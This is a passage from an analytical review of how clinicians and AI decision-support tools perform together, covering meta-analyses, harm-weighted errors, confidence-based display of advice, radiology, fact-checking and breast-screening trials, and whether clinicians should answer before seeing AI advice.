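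The test conditions probably favoured the AI. Liévin's physicians had to use an unfamiliar text chat and couldn't examine anyone. Brodeur's comparison used only text, without images. MIRA's virtual patient drew its answers from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know much more about the case. Alfonso Valencia, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), describes MIRA and Google's system as research developments rather than systems now used in hospitals.

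A broader review that Bentegeac and colleagues cite found that language models outperformed clinicians in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Such reviews include many older models, so the figure may be too low for current ones. A hospital can't tell from published averages whether its own tool outperforms its own clinicians, so it has to test both on the same cases from its wards.

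### What happened in 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine, and the participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors. To compare results across these tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

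On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combination did not show complementarity.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), although people still did considerably better with the advice than without it. The second case applies to the invented clinician with the stronger AI and to Bentegeac's participants.

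Two tasks from one study by Cabrera and colleagues show the contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. Participants classifying pictures of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

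People's tendency to favour their own answers could also explain part of the pattern. Someone who rarely follows advice loses little when she is more accurate than the AI, but a lot when the AI is more accurate. This can't explain the results for birds, though, where participants with advice scored well above what either they or the AI scored alone. They must sometimes have been able to tell which answer was right.

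In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that people and AI did separate parts. Their average benefit was small and far too uncertain to justify recommending the approach. The meta-analysis therefore mostly measures one way of combining people and AI, and it provides little evidence about arrangements that researchers have not tried.

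### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants were shown the correct answer after each case.

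With feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback it did worse (g = −0.17). Neither result is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The contrast was stronger where the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). A plausible reason is that an explanation makes any answer look more convincing until people learn which kinds of explanation accompany wrong answers.

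The estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that provided it may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies with data on individual cases, they found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI, but only when the cases offered useful clues about when the AI would be right.

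Their argument matters in medicine because a clinician uses a tool for months, not for 30 cases. If she learns its weaknesses over that time, a short experiment will underestimate the team. But a hospital is often a poor place to learn them, because the outcome may arrive weeks later, at another clinic or not at all. Even prompt outcomes may not be enough. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every patient's outcome and still didn't notice that the AI's labels were useless.

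A hospital can test Berger's argument by running a longer trial, telling clinicians the confirmed diagnosis after each case and scoring the early and late cases separately. If the correction rate rises and the misled rate falls, an average over the whole trial will understate how the team performs once clinicians know the tool. But if the improvement depends on feedback that the wards can't provide, the early scores are a better guide to performance there.

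### Clinicians working with language models

Vaccaro's search ended in June 2023, before most trials of language models with clinicians. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. They could combine only two to estimate diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect, including serious harm.

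Two studies that scored diagnosis or management more broadly gave a clearer average benefit of 4.88 percentage points, with an interval from 0.65 to 9.12. The prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study in a new setting would probably fall, matters more to a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool. It ran from about −32 to +41 points, so the average benefit is a poor guide for any particular hospital.

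Language models did not save time overall. They improved the quality of clinical documents, but roughly 26–36% of the documents contained factual errors, so measuring quality alone would have missed a serious problem. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with it did not always do better than it did. In an older randomized study in *Toward a test*, physicians working alone included the right diagnosis in their top ten for 44.4% of 302 difficult published cases. With a model based on Google's PaLM 2 they did so for 51.7%, and the model alone did so for 59.1%, which is the usual order. A separate analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, also concluded that clinicians and AI rarely achieve full complementarity.

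AI advice can still be worth showing to clinicians when the two together perform worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing the team with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Most hospitals are in this position, so their practical choice is between a clinician with advice and a clinician without it. The AI's own score is still worth measuring because it shows how much good advice clinicians are failing to use.

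### Weighting errors by harm

An average counts every error equally. In the 1,000-case example, showing the advice corrected 80 errors and caused 30. Suppose two of the corrected errors were severe, such as a missed heart attack, and 78 were minor, such as an unnecessary scan. Suppose five of the new errors were severe and 25 were minor. The team would make 50 fewer errors in total than the clinician alone, but the number of severe errors would rise by three.

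To decide whether this is an improvement, the hospital has to say how many minor errors are as bad as one severe error. If one severe error is as bad as 20 minor ones, the advice prevents 118 units of harm (78 + 2 × 20) and causes 125 (25 + 5 × 20). At that weighting, patients are slightly worse off even though accuracy has gone up by five percentage points.

Nobody can justify a weight of exactly 20, but the hospital doesn't need an exact figure. The advice prevents as much harm as it causes when one severe error counts for about 18 minor ones. Doctors and patients who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that a missed heart attack is much worse than 18 unnecessary scans, in which case the advice fails the test. If the break-even figure had been 500, they might instead have agreed to show the advice.

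The general method is to apply the gain formula separately to each kind of error, multiply each result by its weight, and add them up. The correction and misled rates also need separate estimates for each kind of error, because a clinician may easily dismiss a false alarm but accept a false reassurance. Estimates for severe errors will be rough because these errors are rare, and the number of AI errors in the test set limits how much any trial can reveal about them.

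AI advice can also change the risk of harm without changing accuracy. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, she may replace a harmless wrong answer with the AI's dangerous one. The accuracy formula counts this as no change, so the hospital needs to compare how harmful her answers could be before and after the advice, including when she and the AI were both wrong.

High scores on standard medical tests are only limited evidence that an AI will avoid severe errors. *Toward a test* describes the NOHARM benchmark, which tested the recommendations of 31 language models on 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and the models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on existing tests of medical knowledge and general ability.

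The same reasoning can justify keeping a clinician involved when the AI is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. With the stronger AI, the clinician could rescue at most 16 cases in 1,000, but those might include most of the dangerous ones. The hospital would have to check that she does rescue them, because she might be right on her own and then change her mind after seeing the AI's advice.

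Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. In a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, AI assistance did not improve average accuracy, but it helped some radiologists and may have harmed others. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports Rajpurkar's warning that giving everyone the same AI masks these "winners and losers".

Groups of patients can differ in the same way. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients are over 85 and that the AI performs badly for them. In this group, only the AI is right in 6 cases and only the clinician is right in 30. With both rates at 50%, the advice corrects 3 errors and causes 15, so 12 more of these patients get a wrong answer. Among the other 900 patients, it corrects 77 errors and causes 15, a gain of 62. The overall gain is still 50, and a report that gave only that figure would not show the harm to the oldest patients. If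 the hospital withheld the advice only for patients over 85, the gain would rise to 62.

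## Choosing the cases in which the clinician sees the advice

A hospital can decide whether to show the advice based on a fact about the patient, such as being over 85 in the last example. It can also base the decision on how confident the AI is or on what the clinician has already written. For each case, it can show the advice, withhold it, show it only when it contradicts an answer the clinician has recorded, or use the AI's output without showing it to her. To use the output without showing it, software might send a worrying scan to two radiologists instead of one, or combine the AI's answer with the clinician's after she has finished.

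### Sorting cases by the AI's confidence

Many models give a probability with each answer. A probability near 0% or 100% means the model is confident, and one near 50% means it is unsure. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The tool is confident in 700 and unsure in 300, and the correction rate and the misled rate are both 50%.

| | Confident (700 cases) | Unsure (300 cases) |
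|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 60 | 30 |
| Only the clinician right | 7 | 45 |
| Errors the advice corrects | 30 | 15 |
| New errors the advice causes | 3.5 | 22.5 |
| Gain from showing the advice | +26.5 | −7.5 |

Showing the advice in every case gains 19 correct decisions. Withholding it in the 300 unsure cases gains 26.5.

As with the patients over 85, the harm is not visible in the overall figures. Across all 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 90 and only the clinician in 52. In the unsure cases, only the AI is right in 30 and only the clinician in 45, so showing the advice there would be justified only if the correction rate were more than one and a half times the misled rate (45 ÷ 30).

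The hospital could gain still more by issuing the AI's answers directly in the confident cases. That would correct all 60 errors, because no clinician could reject the right answers, and add 7 new ones, for a net gain of 53. Where law or safety rules this out, the best available net gain is 26.5.

If the two rates stay the same, showing advice only when it contradicts the clinician gains 19, the same as showing all of it. The formula counts only the cases where she and the AI disagree, and she sees the advice in all of those under either policy. Showing only contradictory advice can therefore save time, but it leads to better decisions than showing all of it only if it changes how she responds.

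### How the confidence rule can fail

The 50% rates are unlikely to hold in both groups. A clinician who sees that the AI gives a probability of only 55% may discount its advice. If that lowers the misled rate to 30% in the unsure cases and leaves the correction rate at 50%, showing the advice there gains 1.5 cases instead of losing 7.5. But cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her, and she may then follow its advice more often. If both rates rise to 70%, the loss grows to 10.5 cases. A hospital therefore has to measure the rates separately for each group.

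In the example, the hospital would see about 15 corrections and 22 or 23 new errors among the unsure cases, and chance alone could easily produce a split that uneven. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, it would need about 1,500 unsure cases. A small pilot therefore can't establish whether the advice does harm, and if a hospital divides its cases into many small groups, the advice will seem harmful in some of them just by chance.

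A blank screen can also affect the clinician's decision. If she knows that the AI withholds advice when it is unsure, she may look harder. If she doesn't know this, she may take the blank screen as an all-clear, especially with a tool that normally marks abnormalities. If false reassurance made her wrong in just 8 of the 300 cases that she would otherwise have got right, withholding the advice would be worse than showing it. The screen should at least distinguish "the AI found nothing" from "the AI is too unsure to advise", and a trial should compare the decisions clinicians make when the screen is blank with those of clinicians who have no AI at all.

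The rule also relies on the model's probabilities meaning the same thing from month to month. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system in England's National Health Service. The researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. Its scores had shifted from those in the older test data, so the researchers had to reset the thresholds. A shift like that would silently change which clinicians got advice under a rule based on confidence.

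No general formula for combining the clinician's and the AI's opinions can replace local data. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration (2024)* considers a clinician and an AI who both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the cases to which either gives 60%, 60% turn out positive. A fixed rule then converts each pair of probabilities into a yes or a no. The paper proves that such a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate of the two only if it essentially always follows the same one. For example, both could give 60% to a group of films none of which shows a tumour, as long as other films balance the averages. A rule that turned two ratings of 60% into a yes would then be wrong on the whole group. The guarantee fails only because it has to cover every conceivable set of cases, so a hospital with data on how its clinicians' and its tool's answers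 are related can still do better than either alone.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers

The pattern in the invented example has appeared among real radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) explain why AI assistance did not improve the average accuracy of the 227 radiologists in the experiment mentioned in the last section. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the clinical history. The AI, a 2019 model, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The standard for a right answer was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

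The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' assessments when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was unsure. The predictions also improved assessments when the radiologist was unsure and made them worse when the radiologist was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow raised both a radiologist's suspicion and the AI's estimate, she counted the shadow twice by treating the estimate as entirely separate evidence. According to their mathematical analysis, underweighting alone could never make her perform worse than she did without the AI, but double counting can.

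They then calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists behaved. Most cases went to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Many more would have gone to radiologists with access to the prediction if they had combined the information correctly.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study outside medicine, gives a partly different answer. Its participants were American adults, recruited online in 2024, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, and for every statement they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. They were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, but outside that range they would have done better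 to follow it. When the estimate was 50%, so that following the AI was no better than guessing, they were right 62% of the time.

The researchers used these results to choose five policies and tested them on about 2,000 new participants. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |
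| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.7% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |

The recommended policy is therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and show clinicians its prediction in the uncertain ones, which is nearly the opposite of withholding uncertain advice. However, almost all the benefit came from letting the AI decide. Showing clinicians the prediction added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

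Most hospitals can't automate, so the last three rows matter more for them. People did clearly better when they saw the AI's probability than when it was hidden, and the first-stage results gave no reason to hide it at any level of confidence. They did just as well when the display reduced the probability to three levels. In the middle level, everyone saw 57%, whatever the AI's actual estimate was. So for uncertain statements, a rough indication that the AI's estimate was uncertain worked as well as the exact number. A hospital could show clinicians a similar message in uncertain cases.

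Uncertain advice harmed the radiologists but not the fact-checkers. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers' judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20), so they had little shared information to count twice. They could search the web, and the AI could not. The two groups also made different mistakes, with the fact-checkers mainly trusting their own information too much and the radiologists giving the AI's too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, and that amateurs do the opposite.

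If this is right, withholding uncertain advice should help most when the clinician and the AI work from the same image, and least when the AI uses information the clinician hasn't seen, such as ten years of blood results. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

The August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper also estimates results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The AI alone would judge 86.4% of the statements correctly, and the best mixture of automation and human judgment would reach 86.7%. In that mixture, people would decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. If people decided every statement after seeing the AI's probability, they would get 83.0% right. These figures are projections from people's responses to GPT-4o, with no new participants, and 12 of 20 apparent errors by the newer model came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.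 Still, they suggest that when an AI is very accurate, showing its advice to people who are free to reject it can lead to less accurate decisions than using the AI alone.

Any rule based on confidence is also harder to apply to language models. GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.3% when the researchers read its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", but 67.5% when they asked it to state a probability. Newer reasoning models often provide only a stated probability, which tends to be a round number. A hospital that wants to sort cases by a chatbot's confidence should first check that the chatbot makes fewer errors when it states higher confidence.

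### Advice on request and advice on contradiction

Many tools put the advice behind a button and let the clinician choose whether to see it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement and the contradiction rule in online experiments with members of the public in Germany. The participants saw two photographs and decided whether they showed the same man. The advice came from an openly available face-recognition model that was right in 92.5% of cases.

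When 80 participants could press a button to request advice, they did so on about 27% of the pairs. They were more likely to follow advice they had asked for than advice that appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. This helped when the AI was right but didn't protect them when it was wrong. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's errors but also missed its corrections. Overall, they did no better or worse than with advice on the screen from the start. In another experiment, participants always saw the AI's verdict but could also ask for a similarity score. They seemed to ask when they doubted the verdict, and then did worse, mostly because they rejected correct verdicts.

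Under the contradiction rule, each of 86 participants first recorded an answer, and the software showed the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when the verdict appeared immediately, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The published percentages also give the two rates. Before seeing any advice, participants were right in about 88.3% of cases. They corrected 59% of their errors when the AI was right, which added 5.8 points, and abandoned 16% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, which subtracted 0.9 points. The gain formula gives 88.3 + 5.8 − 0.9 = 93.2%, the accuracy Kokje and colleagues measured.

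In about a quarter of the AI's errors, the participant had already given the same wrong answer, so no alert appeared. Counting these cases, participants under the contradiction rule ended up agreeing with the AI in 38% of its errors, compared with 28% when its verdict was visible from the start. Kokje and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared errors, and when they exclude those cases, the contradiction rule does better. But this comparison is biased in favor of the contradiction rule, because people who see the verdict at once presumably make some of the same mistakes, and theirs are still counted.

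### A safety net in German breast screening

A much larger study tested a contradiction rule on real patients. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read every set of mammograms. If either finds the images suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI support.

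The software gave advice only when the AI was confident. It tagged 57% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It scored about 1.5% as highly suspicious but showed nothing for them at first. If the radiologist called one of these normal, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist could change the reading or keep it. The remaining examinations, about 40%, came with no advice.

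After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, so radiologists found the extra cancers without recalling more women.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough to qualify for a safety-net alert. The alert appeared in only 2,233 of them, because in the others the radiologist had already seen something suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, which is close to the whole difference between the groups. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

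About one alert in eleven therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and no one yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Follow-up over two to three years should show this and whether the extra detection prevents later disease. That benefit is uncertain because 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancer per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

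PRAIM was not randomized, and the "normal" tags unexpectedly biased the comparison. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. The women in the AI group were therefore less likely to have cancer to begin with. Eisemann and colleagues replaced their planned analysis with one that adjusts for this, and the result held up in a range of checks. Other selective displays could have the same problem, because a label meant to save time can also affect which cases radiologists read with the AI.

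The reassuring tags may also have made some radiologists look less carefully. Among examinations that the AI classed as normal, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group (20 cancers) and about 23 per 100,000 in the control group (25 cancers). The numbers are small and the groups were not strictly comparable, so this difference may mean nothing, but radiologists did spend about half as long reading tagged examinations. Any cancers they missed should appear in the follow-up.

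### Using the AI without showing its answer

If clinicians often combine AI advice badly with their own judgment, one solution is a deferral algorithm, which decides for each case whether to use the AI's answer or leave the decision to a clinician. CoDoC, an early and well-known example that Google researchers published in 2023, learned from past cases at which AI scores clinicians had been more accurate than the AI, and deferred to clinicians at those scores. A retrospective mammography study by Leibig and colleagues, which PRAIM's designers built on, found that using the AI's answer when its confidence was high and leaving the other cases to radiologists did better than either the AI or radiologists alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows (2026)*, which is not about medicine, describes a method that releases as many AI answers as possible while keeping the error rate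 among them below a chosen level, and sends the rest to experts.

These algorithms usually assume that clinicians will decide the deferred cases as well as they did before. But a clinician who gets only the difficult cases may take more care, or tire sooner, than one who reads every case, and she will soon realise that the AI couldn't settle any of the cases she gets. A retrospective calculation can't determine which of these effects would occur.

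In PRAIM, the radiologists' reading workload would have fallen by 57% if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. However, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations. A hospital would have to explain to a patient why no person had looked for her cancer, and it doesn't have to explain its recall rate to patients in the same way.

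Pranav Rajpurkar, an investigator in the radiologist experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed a broader approach in 2025 called role separation. A department would give the AI and the radiologist different parts of the work or different cases, instead of having them judge the same image together. The radiologist experiment supports the idea because it found few cases suited to a radiologist assisted by AI. But there is little direct evidence, since only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis described earlier divided a task in advance.

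In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI risk scores determined how many radiologists read each woman's images, but a radiologist always decided the result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists' opinions were not independent of the AI's, because the radiologists could see every risk score and, for scores from 8 to 10, marks on the images.

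Eisemann and colleagues report that an early analysis found about 20% more cancers in the AI group and a small rise in recalls, from 2.0% to 2.2%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest follow-up, a count of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. This count matters more than the number of cancers found at screening, because finding more harmless cancers would not reduce it.

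There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse. *Science Media Centre Spain's A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves (2026)* describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that AI support prevented any interval cancers. Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI support, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

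This is the best evidence so far for any of the arrangements in this section, because it comes from a randomized trial with real patients and two years of follow-up. But MASAI tested the whole package, so its results can't separate the benefit of sending the riskiest examinations to two readers from the benefit of the scores and marks. A hospital that adopted only the scores and marks might not get the same result.

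Another way to use AI without showing its advice to the clinician is to collect their diagnoses separately and combine them by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that simulated this with over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases by medical professionals and five language models of the ChatGPT-4 generation. Groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. Adding even one model to a group of people substantially improved accuracy. The researchers attribute this to people and models making different errors, and a human often knew the answer when the models failed.

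Pooling works best for open-ended diagnosis. When there are hundreds of possible answers, two independent sources seldom choose the same wrong one, so agreement between them is good evidence. On a yes-or-no question, one clinician and one AI can only agree or cancel each other out. In the first 1,000-case example in the last section, they disagreed on 220 cases, and the AI was right in 160 of them. A hospital that sent those 220 cases to a second doctor would beat the AI alone only if she got more than 73% of them right, and it would pay for a second opinion on more than a fifth of its patients. Pooling also added little in the fact-checking study, which used yes-or-no questions. A statistical rule that used both the participants' probabilities and the AI's reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% from automating the confident cases.

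All the pooled diagnoses came from written cases, and none was used to treat a patient. Pooling also requires the clinician to make her diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, her diagnosis is not a separate opinion, and the pool counts the AI twice.

### Whether to show the advice every time

A serious objection to showing advice selectively is that it treats clinicians as incapable of learning, since more information can't harm a person who uses it properly. MIT IDE's interview with Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and the fact-checking studies, describes two alternatives. One is to train people to reason better about probabilities. The other is to build AI that focuses on what the clinician is not already looking at, which would prevent the double counting.

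Training clinicians and rebuilding the tools would both be better than hiding advice if they worked. But the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did much worse when the AI's recommendations contained errors, and a hospital usually buys its tools and can't rebuild them. Until a hospital can show that its clinicians handle uncertain advice well, it has to base its policy on how they handle it now.

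Selective display also makes it harder for clinicians to learn what the tool is bad at. A doctor who sees only confident advice may come to think the tool is infallible, and she will be less prepared when confident advice is wrong. The hospital can show her the withheld predictions after the diagnoses are confirmed, when they can no longer mislead her about the patient. It should record those predictions even if it doesn't show them to her, because it needs them to check the rule for withholding advice and may have to explain why it withheld advice that was right.

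The breast screening results are a good argument for running AI software on every woman's mammograms, but not for showing clinicians its output every time. Topol argues for using AI on all mammograms, and points out that the real-world studies and MASAI found no significant rise in recalls. In PRAIM, the software analysed every examination, but the alerts that led to 204 cancer diagnoses appeared in fewer than one in a hundred examinations.

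I think the strongest objection to a confidence rule is that it ignores how much harm an error would do. A model that gives a 30% probability of a blood clot in the lung is unsure, but 30% is more than enough to justify a scan. A rule that hid every uncertain prediction would hide this one. Suppose that 5 of the 30 unsure cases in which only the AI is right are emergencies like this, that every other error is minor, and that one missed emergency is as bad as 20 minor errors. Showing the advice in the unsure cases then prevents harm equal to 62.5 minor errors and causes harm equal to 22.5, even though it lowers the number of correct decisions. For dangerous conditions, the threshold for showing advice should therefore depend on the probability at which a doctor would order a test, not on how sure the AI is.

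## Showing advice before, during or after the clinician's own judgment

After choosing which cases come with advice, a hospital still has to decide when to show it. Whichever answer comes first, the AI's or the clinician's, can become the anchor, and experiments have had conflicting results about which order leads to better decisions. With a language model, the order can also change the advice.

### Three procedures and the reasons for them

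In an AI-first procedure, the clinician reads the software's output before she looks at the images or the notes. She then studies the case and records one decision. Seeing the output early can direct her to a spot she would have overlooked, or prompt her to consider a rare disease before she settles on a common one. The procedure also suits emergencies, where waiting for her opinion would delay treatment.

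In a concurrent procedure, the clinician sees the case and the advice on the screen together, moves between them as she likes, and records one decision. She can check each suggestion against the evidence as she reads, and she never has to reopen a case she thought she had finished. For some work, no other arrangement is practical. During an endoscopy, for example, a small growth may be in view for only a few seconds, so the mark has to appear while the growth is still visible.

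In a clinician-first procedure, the clinician studies the case and records an answer before the software shows its advice. She then keeps or changes her answer and records a final decision. This is the best-known form of cognitive forcing. It makes her gather evidence and commit to an interpretation before she can rely on the software's answer. Other forms delay the advice by a few seconds or show it only when she asks.

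AI-first and concurrent procedures are hard to separate in practice. If the AI's box is already on the image when the clinician opens it, the clinician will probably look inside the box first, whatever the hospital intended. Researchers also use the names differently, so readers can't tell from a paper's label alone what the participants saw.

### Early evidence from dog X-rays

By 2022, several research groups had tested having members of the public answer before seeing AI advice, with mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice, but other experiments found only a marginal gain in accuracy or no difference. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this ordering with experts, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each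 of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven of them saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray, and the other eight recorded their answers before seeing the output.

The AI gave a probability for every finding and put a red triangle next to those at 60% or above. A finding at 58% is about as likely to be real as one at 61%, so a large jump in how often radiologists report findings at that threshold is probably due to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. The triangle therefore had nearly twice as much influence on radiologists who saw it from the start.

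The additional influence improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On findings where radiologists normally agree, the concurrent group was 96% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the group that answered first. When the AI was wrong, the concurrent group was 62% accurate and the other group 66%. Across all findings, the concurrent group scored 91% and the other group 90%. We can't learn much from these overall scores, since only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%.

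The radiologists who answered first made little use of the advice, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful than the concurrent group did. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision even when the reversal led to a better result. Answering first did not take longer, however, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

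The order made little difference for findings that would need immediate care. The concurrent group reported 67% of the critical findings that the AI had flagged, and the other group reported 65%. The gap was wider for less serious findings, at 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the dangerous findings more carefully regardless of the display. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and with 19 participants a gap of a few points may be chance.

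### A language model as the first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing a language model's advice before and after the physician's own judgment. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh and colleagues' first trial. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that had detailed instructions for working with a physician.

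Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the software and could use its analysis from the start. Those in the clinician-first group wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the software. In both groups, the AI listed five diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The clinician-first group saw this table immediately, while it was optional for the AI-first group. Physicians in both groups could discuss the case with the AI before submitting their final answers.

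The AI-first group scored 85% and the clinician-first group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The adjusted difference between the two orders was 3.0 points in favour of AI-first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), which was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a useful advantage for AI-first, though it does make a large advantage for clinician-first unlikely.

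The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's care. The groups did equally well at listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point difference came from one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs confirmation, but it is a reason to be cautious about claims that physicians should always answer first.

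The 75% baseline is the average of the clinician-first group's first answers, not the score of a separate group. These clinicians knew that help was coming, as did the participants in Bentegeac and colleagues' nephrology experiment. Knowing this probably didn't exaggerate the benefit of the AI much, because the doctors who worked without the chatbot in Goh's trial had a median score of 74% on the same cases.

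The paper gives the AI's score on its own as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The higher figure seems to be the median, given as 89.5% in the discussion, and the lower one the average. Neither figure suggests that the physicians added to what the AI could do alone.

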